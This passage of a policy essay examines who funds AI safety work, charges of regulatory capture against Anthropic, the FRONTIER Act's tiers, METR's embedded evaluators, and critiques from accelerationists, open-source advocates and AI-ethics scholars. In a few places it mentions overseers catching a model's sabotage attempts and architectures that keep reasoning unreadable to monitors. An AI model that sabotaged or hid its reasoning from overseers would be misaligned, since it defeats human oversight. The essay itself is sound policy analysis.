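The funders also support rival approaches. Berger says Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets. SFF supported MIRI, which wants a halt, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right. SFF also has a main panel of evaluators and separate panels for fairness and freedom, and they disagree. The main panel recommended $1.53 million for the AI Futures Project, the freedom panel $361,000 and the fairness panel nothing. That gap may exaggerate the disagreement, since evaluators have less reason to fund a group that others are already funding. Transformer's criticism of Public First Action is a better sign of independence, because Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

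Smaller funders can also start projects that a large funder later expands. Timaeus began with $143,000 from four people distributing money through the funding platform Manifund in 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million grant, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. The example supports the case for having many funders, but it also shows how much a project's growth can depend on one of them. It would be more reassuring if a group that Coefficient had turned down could raise a comparable sum elsewhere.

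The best defence of philanthropic funding is that somebody has to pay for work that benefits everyone. A reliable way of monitoring AI would protect people who never paid for it, so companies and governments each have a reason to leave the expense to others. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, few donors were thinking seriously about the danger. Reich thinks foundations exist to fund long, unpopular experiments like this one.

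But his defence also requires donors to hand successful experiments over for the public to judge. That was easy to put off in 2019, when Coefficient gave $250,000 to the students who started MATS, but it is harder now that one funder commits $1 billion a year. This strengthens the case for a public funder as well. Researchers could then publish something Coefficient might dislike and still have somewhere else to apply for funding.

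## The charge of regulatory capture

People who got rich at Anthropic may soon pay for much of the research on AI's dangers, while the company asks Congress for laws against those dangers. Some critics think it wants the laws because they would hurt its competitors. They accuse it of *regulatory capture*, which means bending regulation away from the public interest. Regulated companies usually do this, but other interests can too.

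### What counts as capture

The classic account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping new competitors out. He was disputing the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

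The public rarely resists, because each person loses little. Suppose a rule raises the price of a product by $1 for each of 100 million customers, and five firms share the extra $100 million. Each firm gains $20 million and has good reason to pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any customer will write to her representative to save a dollar.

Stigler's thesis is about what usually happens, so it can't show that anyone captured a particular rule. Some definitions of capture are too broad to help. The one *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes from Ernesto Dal Bó covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. On that definition, a patients' group that wins a badly needed drug safety law may have captured the regulator.

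Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser has to say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the interest of the accused. She also has to show that the accused wanted this change and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Profiting from a rule isn't enough to prove capture. Seat belt makers profit from a law requiring seat belts, but the public may need the law anyway.

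Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no rule at all, from weak capture, in which the rule is worse than it should be but still better than none.

Sincere people often want the same rule as people who profit from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. A politician could take money from the bootleggers and defend the laws on the Baptists' moral grounds. One AI company can contain both kinds of supporter. A researcher at Anthropic may want a safety law because she fears a disaster, while a shareholder may want it because it would slow down Google.

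A company can capture officials with money, by donating to a campaign or offering a well-paid job, but officials can also adopt an industry's outlook without receiving anything. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. He argues that financial regulators deferred to bankers before the 2008 crisis partly because they admired the bankers and moved in the same social circles. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the similar point that capture need not be corrupt.

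AI regulation is especially open to this kind of capture because officials know much less than the companies do, and what they know goes out of date quickly. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that officials who recognise their ignorance ask experts for help, and that the dominant companies providing this help have an interest in the outcome.

The safety community could capture a regulator in the same way. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI's neglected effects on skills and addiction, counts regulation as captured when it serves any special interest group, not only the regulated industry. If an agency hired all its engineers from one training programme for safety researchers, nobody would need to bribe them to write the rules their old teachers wanted. But an official who agrees with safety researchers after examining their evidence isn't captured, and it can be hard to tell the two cases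 apart from outside. A useful sign is whether she demands equally good evidence from people she already agrees with.

### How a safety rule can favour large companies

A rule can help large companies even if it treats every company alike. If a safety law costs each AI developer $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork, that is 20 per cent of revenue for a firm that earns $50 million, but 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The large firm might willingly accept that cost if the law would drive the small one out of the market.

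Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small firms. The main federal example is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to committee the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

The bill, in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. It gives developers more duties as they get larger, measuring revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

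| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

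A developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to enter a higher tier. A firm earning $50 million a year takes in $150 million over three years, so it easily passes the revenue threshold for a large developer. But it would not have to pay for an audit until it had also spent nearly seven times that $150 million on AI.

The spending threshold limits how heavy the burden can be. A developer that has just become large spends about $333 million a year on AI. If the extra duties cost it $10 million a year, they add

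10 / 333 ≈ 3 per cent

to that spending. For a developer that has just become very large, the same $10 million would add 0.3 per cent. The rule still favours the bigger firm, but by far less than in the first example.

The penalties are heavier for small firms relative to their revenue. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules faces a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Thirty days at the maximum for one violation would cost $30 million, which is 60 per cent of annual revenue for a $50 million firm and 0.06 per cent for a $50 billion one. A court could impose much less, but a nervous investor will still notice the maximum.

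Thresholds also go out of date. California's main AI safety law uses the same figure of 10²⁶ calculations, and JD Supra cites a projection that about 30 models could exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Large companies therefore couldn't persuade the official to extend the law to smaller rivals, but they could press for thresholds high enough to exempt themselves.

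### Rules that require one design

A law about AI architecture could favour some companies over others, whatever their size. Suppose Congress required every advanced model to do its reasoning in readable text. A company that already built its models this way would have to change almost nothing. A competitor that had spent $2 billion developing recurrent depth, which lets a model reason without writing its steps out, would have to abandon much of that work.

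Exempting small firms would help less here. A start-up could develop a new architecture under the exemption, but once it grew large enough for the law to apply, it would have to abandon the product that made it grow. Investors would expect this and might never fund the company.

Legislators could instead set a standard for the result, such as requiring that an overseer catch 95 per cent of a model's attempts at sabotage, and let companies choose how to meet it. A company with an opaque architecture could then comply by finding another way to monitor it. But the test could still favour one design. If the only approved way to measure detection is to read the model's chain of thought, the standard in effect bans designs that don't produce a readable one.

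The FRONTIER Act's safety framework and assessment rules avoid most of this problem because they don't name an architecture. Their test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But this leaves a very large value judgement to company staff and private verifiers.

The 2026 proposals to keep AI reasoning readable are a poor fit for the charge of capture. OpenAI employees wrote one of them, and they wanted companies to give up a technique that OpenAI had reportedly used. If so, the proposal would have hurt their own employer. A competitor could still have supported it to hurt OpenAI, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because the companies keep their architectures secret.

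### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

David Sacks, then a White House adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay arguing that people were right to be afraid of AI as well as hopeful about it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

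Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller answer, saying that the company had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that it had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's law. The law's heavier duties do apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His point about customers is less convincing, because Anthropic can want start-ups to buy Claude, its AI model, and still not want any of them to build a rival.

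Amodei expected to hear the charge again when he called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan, in which AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

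According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption from competition law so that competing companies can discuss limits with each other. Stigler's work gives economists reason to be suspicious of this request. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can save a lot of money at their customers' expense, which is one reason competition law exists. An agreement could still be worth having, but a government that granted the exemption would have to check that companies used it only for safety.

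The second part of the essay, published on 30 November, is more specific. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists what Amodei wants from a federal law. The law would apply only to companies with the most advanced models. They would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, accept testing and embedded evaluators, and meet safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. Regulators could block a training run or a release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for the harm they cause.

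According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks replied that Amodei's lobbyists were actually asking Congress for a law that would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and about a hundredth of what the leading models now take to train. A start-up that adapted someone else's open-weight model of that size would then "presumably" face the full set of rules.

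If Anthropic is asking for this, it is Sacks's best evidence. But under the FRONTIER Act, the expensive duties depend on revenue and spending as well as the threshold for models, so such a start-up would at most have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Whether it would face "the full weight" of Anthropic's preferred law depends on whether that law has similar tiers, which Sacks doesn't address. Sacks is a venture capitalist and a long-standing opponent of AI regulation, so his word isn't enough to settle the question.

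### Applying the test to Anthropic

If the public interest requires rules that make a serious AI accident less likely without keeping new companies out of the market, Amodei's published principles do fairly well. They spare small firms, put the heaviest burden on companies like Anthropic, and leave injured people free to sue. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI start-up, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules for leading companies let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". He has a point about who writes the rules. But his complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because a law that applies only to leading companies can't also cover as many small ones as possible.

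Anthropic's conduct in private looks worse than its essays, mainly because of its draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden so much state law that passing nothing might have been as good. Yet Amodei had publicly opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years (CNA, June 2025, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). Anthropic promised a rewrite after the leak, and Amodei's November essay opposes broad federal override. The company may have changed its mind because its critics were right, or because they had learned of the draft. Either way, the draft is evidence that Anthropic was willing to trade away rules that would have bound it.

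Anthropic can also point to sacrifices it has made. It postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a shorter, 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research on more capable ones.

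Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He also says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Such losses are a reason to doubt that the delays serve a capture strategy.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the latest delay is much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when the training starts. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, listing it as a risk in its stock-market prospectus. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the essay made news, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal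 trouble, which is a good reason to believe the delay happened. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for part of the delay, because better security protects its models from theft.

Anthropic could gain in other ways. A legal limit on the speed of AI development would be convenient for it now that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claims first place in a ranking of coding agents. Its reputation for caution also helps it hire. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down so that those companies will copy it. This would benefit the public as well as Anthropic, as long as the practices work.

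Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does think he is asking for too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerously capable AI is six model generations away, in which case six such waits would delay it by 84 days. A company can also influence the law by proposing a mild rule before anyone passes a severe one, and this criticism fits that kind of capture better than it fits a plot to destroy start-ups.

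Sacks hasn't proved his case by Carpenter and Moss's test. Congress has passed no law based on Anthropic's proposal, so there is no federal policy that the company could have moved away from the public interest. California's law did pass with Anthropic's support, but it spares smaller firms most of the burden. The evidence does show that Anthropic has a large financial interest in the rules, and that its draft bill served this interest better than its public statements did. Legislators should therefore read its drafts as skeptically as they would read a climate bill written by an oil company.

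### Capture by weak rules

For their 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy what regulatory capture would look like in the United States, who was influencing policy, and how. The experts mainly feared that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Arguments about Anthropic assume instead that capture produces too much regulation.

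Fifteen of the 17 described companies setting the agenda, for example by deciding which problems officials talk about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven thought that officials deferred to companies because of their status. These numbers show what informed people believed in 2024, not how much any law changed. A different group of 17 might have given different answers.

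Events in Washington have since mostly fitted the experts' fear of weak rules. The ten-year ban on state regulation that Amodei opposed came close to passing in 2025 before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would turn the main state safety laws into a national standard and then stop the states from going further. The plan's release almost exactly fits the experts' description of agenda-setting, because it came when Washington was looking for an approach to adopt and in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders.

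OpenAI's plan would also strengthen the government's centre for testing AI, so it isn't simply an attempt to escape regulation. One national rule is easier to obey than 50 different ones, and the public may benefit from that too. But if Anthropic's draft is suspicious because it would have overridden state laws, OpenAI's plan is suspicious for the same reason. Sacks's preferred outcome, in which companies face few rules of any kind, would suit most of the industry better than either proposal.

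### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator can also be captured. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish their findings without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

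Evaluators with less access have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the bottom, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

METR depends on donations from funders that include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations connected to effective altruism. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR responds to doubts about its independence by saying it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. This rule is much stricter than the one most auditors follow, and it will matter more as Anthropic's newly rich employees look for causes to support.

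Sacks has questioned METR's ties to people and investors around Anthropic, and some of those ties are real. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its staff include former employees of both companies and of Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, whose fund recommended a grant to METR in 2025, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR also depends on the companies for free access to their models. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. Its report on the Hugging Face attack was very damaging to OpenAI, which was supplying it with models at the time. But the report doesn't show how METR would treat Anthropic, whose staff now work beside METR's evaluators every day.

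Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company calls the comparison imperfect. One large difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. Amodei's proposed law would remove this weakness by making embedded evaluators compulsory.

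But legal power doesn't prevent cultural capture. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. An evaluator who eats lunch with Anthropic's researchers and shares their view of which risks matter may find it awkward to write that they have been careless. Rotating the evaluators between companies would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

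Evaluators would be chosen and paid differently under the FRONTIER Act. Very large developers would hire and pay a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, which could revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence from the industry. The bill requires yearly audits of large developers. A developer could not make payment for these audits depend on the result, but it could presumably hire a more agreeable auditor the next year.

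An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is a serious flaw. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and for a sample of their readings to be checked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and their factories cut pollution. An AI law could copy the arrangement by charging developers a fee and letting a public agency assign the verifiers.

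Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't share its architectures with METR because the evaluators may also work with other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. Without that information, even an honest evaluator couldn't tell the public whether a law requiring readable reasoning would burden Anthropic or only its competitors.

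## Objections from accelerationists, open-source advocates and AI-ethics critics

David Sacks sides with the accelerationists, who want developers left alone, and thinks the safety community has too much influence over AI policy. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on racial and gender bias in AI, is a leading AI-ethics critic. She thinks people from the safety community helped start the race to build dangerous AI, and she wants action on the harm AI already does. A policy that satisfied either of them would probably appal the other. Open-source advocates object that safety rules keep powerful models in the hands of a few companies.

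### Accelerationists and the case for markets

*Accelerationists* think AI should advance as fast as possible with few restrictions. The best-known statement of this view is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI.

Marc Andreessen claims that slowing AI down kills people. He wrote that a death "is a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it and somebody stopped that AI from existing, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix.

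Murder is the wrong word. An investor who puts money into a cryptocurrency exchange when he could have funded a cancer drug also leaves people to die who might have lived, and nobody charges him with murder. But Andreessen is right that delay can have victims. Suppose better AI would prevent a million deaths a year and a safety rule delays it by six weeks. The delay costs

1,000,000 × 6 / 52 ≈ 115,000 lives

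Now suppose the rule also makes it less likely that AI will kill all eight billion people alive. It saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers that probability by more than

115,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000014

or about 1 in 70,000. Andreessen could reply that the rule wouldn't lower the probability at all, because the danger is imaginary or the rule doesn't work. He may be right, but then his argument depends on how dangerous AI is, and he can't settle that by counting only the people whom faster AI would save.

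Andreessen's argument about knowledge is better. Jones (2023) reports that he prefers free markets to centralised systems. He takes his reasons from the economist Friedrich Hayek. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that no central planner can know what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and circumstances. Prices let them act on that knowledge without anyone having to collect it.

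The history of AI gives this argument some support. If a committee had met in 2016 to choose the safest AI architecture, it couldn't have chosen the transformer, because nobody had invented it yet. Readable reasoning, which safety researchers now want to protect from competition, was also a by-product of companies competing to build more capable models.

Andreessen also attacks experts as "unelected, and unaccountable", in a passage quoted in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023). An investor who backs a bad technology loses money, whereas an expert who wrongly warns against a good one usually keeps his job. On this view, a developer needs no mandate from voters because customers are free to refuse what it sells.

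### Whether buying a product is a form of consent

A customer who buys a model consents to the price and to the risks she knows about. But OpenAI's customers had no chance to accept or refuse recurrent depth in Astra, because they heard about it from a leak. Most of them also couldn't have judged it. OpenAI can infer from their purchases that they find the model useful, but very little about how much oversight they would give up to get it.

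People who buy nothing haven't consented even in this weak sense. Suppose a million customers each value an AI product at $100 more than they pay for it, and that the product exposes 300 million other people to a one in ten million chance of death. The customers gain $100 million between them. The expected number of deaths is

300,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 30

American government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the product does over $300 million worth of harm. Yet every sale leaves both buyer and seller better off, so neither has a reason to stop.

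Hayek recognized this problem in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he gave factory smoke as an example of harm that falls on people who never agreed to it, and said that something other than prices must regulate such harm. An accelerationist could propose lawsuits. If the company expected to pay $300 million in damages, it would have to charge each of its million customers $300 more, and nobody would buy. Lawsuits would work well for accidents that lawyers can trace and companies can afford to pay for, but not for a disaster that cost far more than the company was worth.

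The market for leading AI models is also much less dispersed than the one Hayek had in mind. A handful of companies can afford to train them, and within each company a few executives choose the architecture, so they are a committee too. Buyers have very unequal influence over those executives. A firm that spends $1 million a year on AI has 5,000 times the buying power of a person who spends $200. 404 Media objects that if markets alone decide how we use technology, venture capitalists like Andreessen will have more say than everyone else.

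Market selection is a poor substitute for public consent when a technology puts outsiders at serious risk. Hayek's point about knowledge is harder to answer, because anyone who persuades the whole industry to avoid recurrent depth also prevents it from discovering whether some version would be easier to oversee. That is a good reason to fund several architectures, to regulate how well people can oversee a model without prescribing its design, and to put an expiry date on any ban.

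### Leading the Future

Accelerationists have also taken their case to voters. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the network supports candidates who want a single national AI framework instead of many different state laws. A campaign-finance specialist quoted in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* calls the network's backers "a really small group of people".

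According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the network spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled. But many of these candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway.

Competitive races are a better test. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent money. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side these groups backed had lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These figures combine the two industries, so they don't give Leading the Future's own record. They also can't show that the money was useless, since the candidates might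 have lost by more without it.

The network's best-known victory came in June, when it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, lost even though Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps to fund, spent $15 million supporting him. Public First spent more than $63 million in total, and ten of its 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI safety bill.

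Both networks largely kept out of the general election. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future made an exception for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the money came from the network's Republican arm and another committee. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes that other committee as closely linked to Leading the Future.

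Some of the winners may disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But the network can succeed without a majority. A federal law must pass both houses of Congress and in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate, so blocking a safety law is much easier than passing one.

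Leading the Future has one advantage over researchers who seek a private agreement about architecture, because voters can reject the candidates it supports. That also makes its route to power more democratic than the one its donors have as investors. But many of its candidates had said little about AI, so a vote for them was hardly an endorsement of Andreessen's views.

### Open-source advocates and the case for access

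A company that offers its model only through its own website can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or cut a customer off. It can't do any of this to someone who has downloaded an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Open-source advocates conclude that access is what makes AI democratic. A university in Kenya can adapt an open-weight model to Swahili without asking permission, and an independent researcher can study it without signing a company's contract. (Strictly, open-source AI requires more than published weights, such as the code and information about the training data, but the political argument is mostly about weights.)

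Open-source advocates think being free not to depend on an AI company does more for legitimacy than having a representative on its board. Safety rules threaten this freedom if only a company that controls every copy of its model can obey them. A rule requiring developers to monitor their models or be able to switch them off would have this effect, because they can't do either to a copy running on a stranger's computer.

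The main fight over this was about SB 1047, a Californian bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024 with the support of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a prominent safety organisation. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

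Critics pointed out that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers, and legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. But the original developer remained responsible for a modified version unless someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying it. If Meta had released a model and someone else had spent $1,000 removing its safeguards, Meta might still have had to answer for the consequences in court. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would discourage companies from sharing models and so harm universities and start-ups.

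Her warning was reasonable, since a cautious company might well have stopped publishing its largest models. The wider claim, that such rules hand control to closed companies, is weaker, because OpenAI and Google, which kept their best models closed, also opposed the bill. After winning changes to the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, so it could miss a small model used for something dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

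Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that debates about such rules should focus on an open model's *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. Suppose 100 criminals a year try to make a poison. If two would succeed using a search engine and three would succeed using an open model, the model is responsible for one extra success. Analysts must also state their assumptions and explain how well existing defences work and how easily people could strengthen them.

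When Kapoor and his co-authors applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not made the comparison. They considered the evidence much stronger for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models make easy to produce and the operator of a closed model can block. Their analysis predates reasoning models, so someone would have to repeat it for current systems before using it to defend them.

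Even a correct test can mislead if people apply it to one release at a time. If each new open model raises a poisoner's chance of success by half a percentage point over the previous model, each one looks almost harmless. Together, twenty releases raise that chance by ten percentage points, and the developer can't recall any of them.

The disagreement continued in 2026 with Sacks's complaint about start-ups that adapt open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act would spare most start-ups, but large developers would have to assess a model's catastrophic risk, which is harder when outsiders can alter the model.

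When models are released openly, an architectural norm meant to keep AI reasoning readable becomes much easier to check but almost impossible to enforce. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's claim about Astra's depth, but they could count the layers of a downloaded model and see whether it loops through them. But they could also download a model that reasons in plain English and retrain it to reason in a way nobody can read.

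### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

People who argue about open models often use the word "democratic" for different things. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four of them:

- Democratising *use* means letting many people use AI, for example through a free chatbot.
- Democratising *development* means letting many people build and adapt it, which open weights make easier.
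- Democratising *profits* means sharing the money it earns, for example through a tax or a public fund.
- Democratising *governance* means giving people a say in decisions about it, such as whether a company may release a model at all.

These goals can conflict. If a company asked a citizens' assembly whether to publish a dangerous model and the assembly refused, governance would become more democratic but development would become less so. A company that gave its best model away might have little profit to share. OpenAI has given hundreds of millions of people access to a chatbot, but its executives still decide how to build the next one.

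Open-source advocates are right that publishing weights spreads power over how models are used. But whoever publishes them decides for everyone else. If Mark Zuckerberg released a model that helped people make weapons, the public would have had no more say in his decision than it had in Astra's architecture, and nobody could reverse it. Open-source advocates have a good argument against letting a few companies control AI, but they still need someone with public authority to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

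### AI-ethics critics and present harms

Researchers in AI ethics study problems such as facial recognition systems that misidentify Black people, software that wrongly accuses families of benefit fraud, and the low pay of workers who label training data. They accuse the safety community of defining "safety" so that these problems become secondary.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most hostile version of this argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The title refers to seven overlapping ideologies, including effective altruism, transhumanism (the aim of improving human beings with technology) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions). Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and argue that the ideologies motivate both the pursuit of artificial general intelligence and much of the effort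 to make it safe.

The history explains how some people came to want general AI, but it can't show that their fears about it are wrong. Someone who has never heard of transhumanism can also worry that nobody will be able to read Astra's reasoning. Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is stronger. A company can test a system that detects tumours because it knows what the system is for, but it can't test a system meant to do everything in the same way, because it can't list all the situations in which that system must be safe. So they want researchers to build AI for defined tasks.

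On this view, nobody should be building general AI, so arguing about whether it should use recurrent depth addresses the wrong question. The safety community can answer that companies are building general systems anyway, and that tests for particular dangers, such as an ability to break into computers, are better than none. That answer is sensible as an emergency measure, but researchers who always start by assuming that general AI is coming may never ask the public whether it wants it.

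Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had advised President Biden on science policy, put the objection more moderately in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They accept that advanced AI may be dangerous, but say that a mainly technical research programme can't make it safe, because the danger depends on who controls a system, what they use it for and what institutions surround it. For example, a model perfectly aligned with the wishes of a brutal police force would be more dangerous because of that alignment. Lazar and Nelson want people who understand societies, and people who live with the effects of AI, to help decide what safety means.

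AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, focuses its criticism on how longtermists reason. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to multiplying a small probability of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people. They argue that the product outweighs any present injustice, and that the calculation leaves no room for rights that people may not trade away. They add that the probability usually comes from a survey of experts' opinions, which is much weaker evidence than a measured frequency.

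Müller and Spielkamp also think that longtermists overlook dangers they can't easily model. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with others against a threat to everybody. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI. They don't offer an estimate, and they admit that more research is needed to show how common this bias is.

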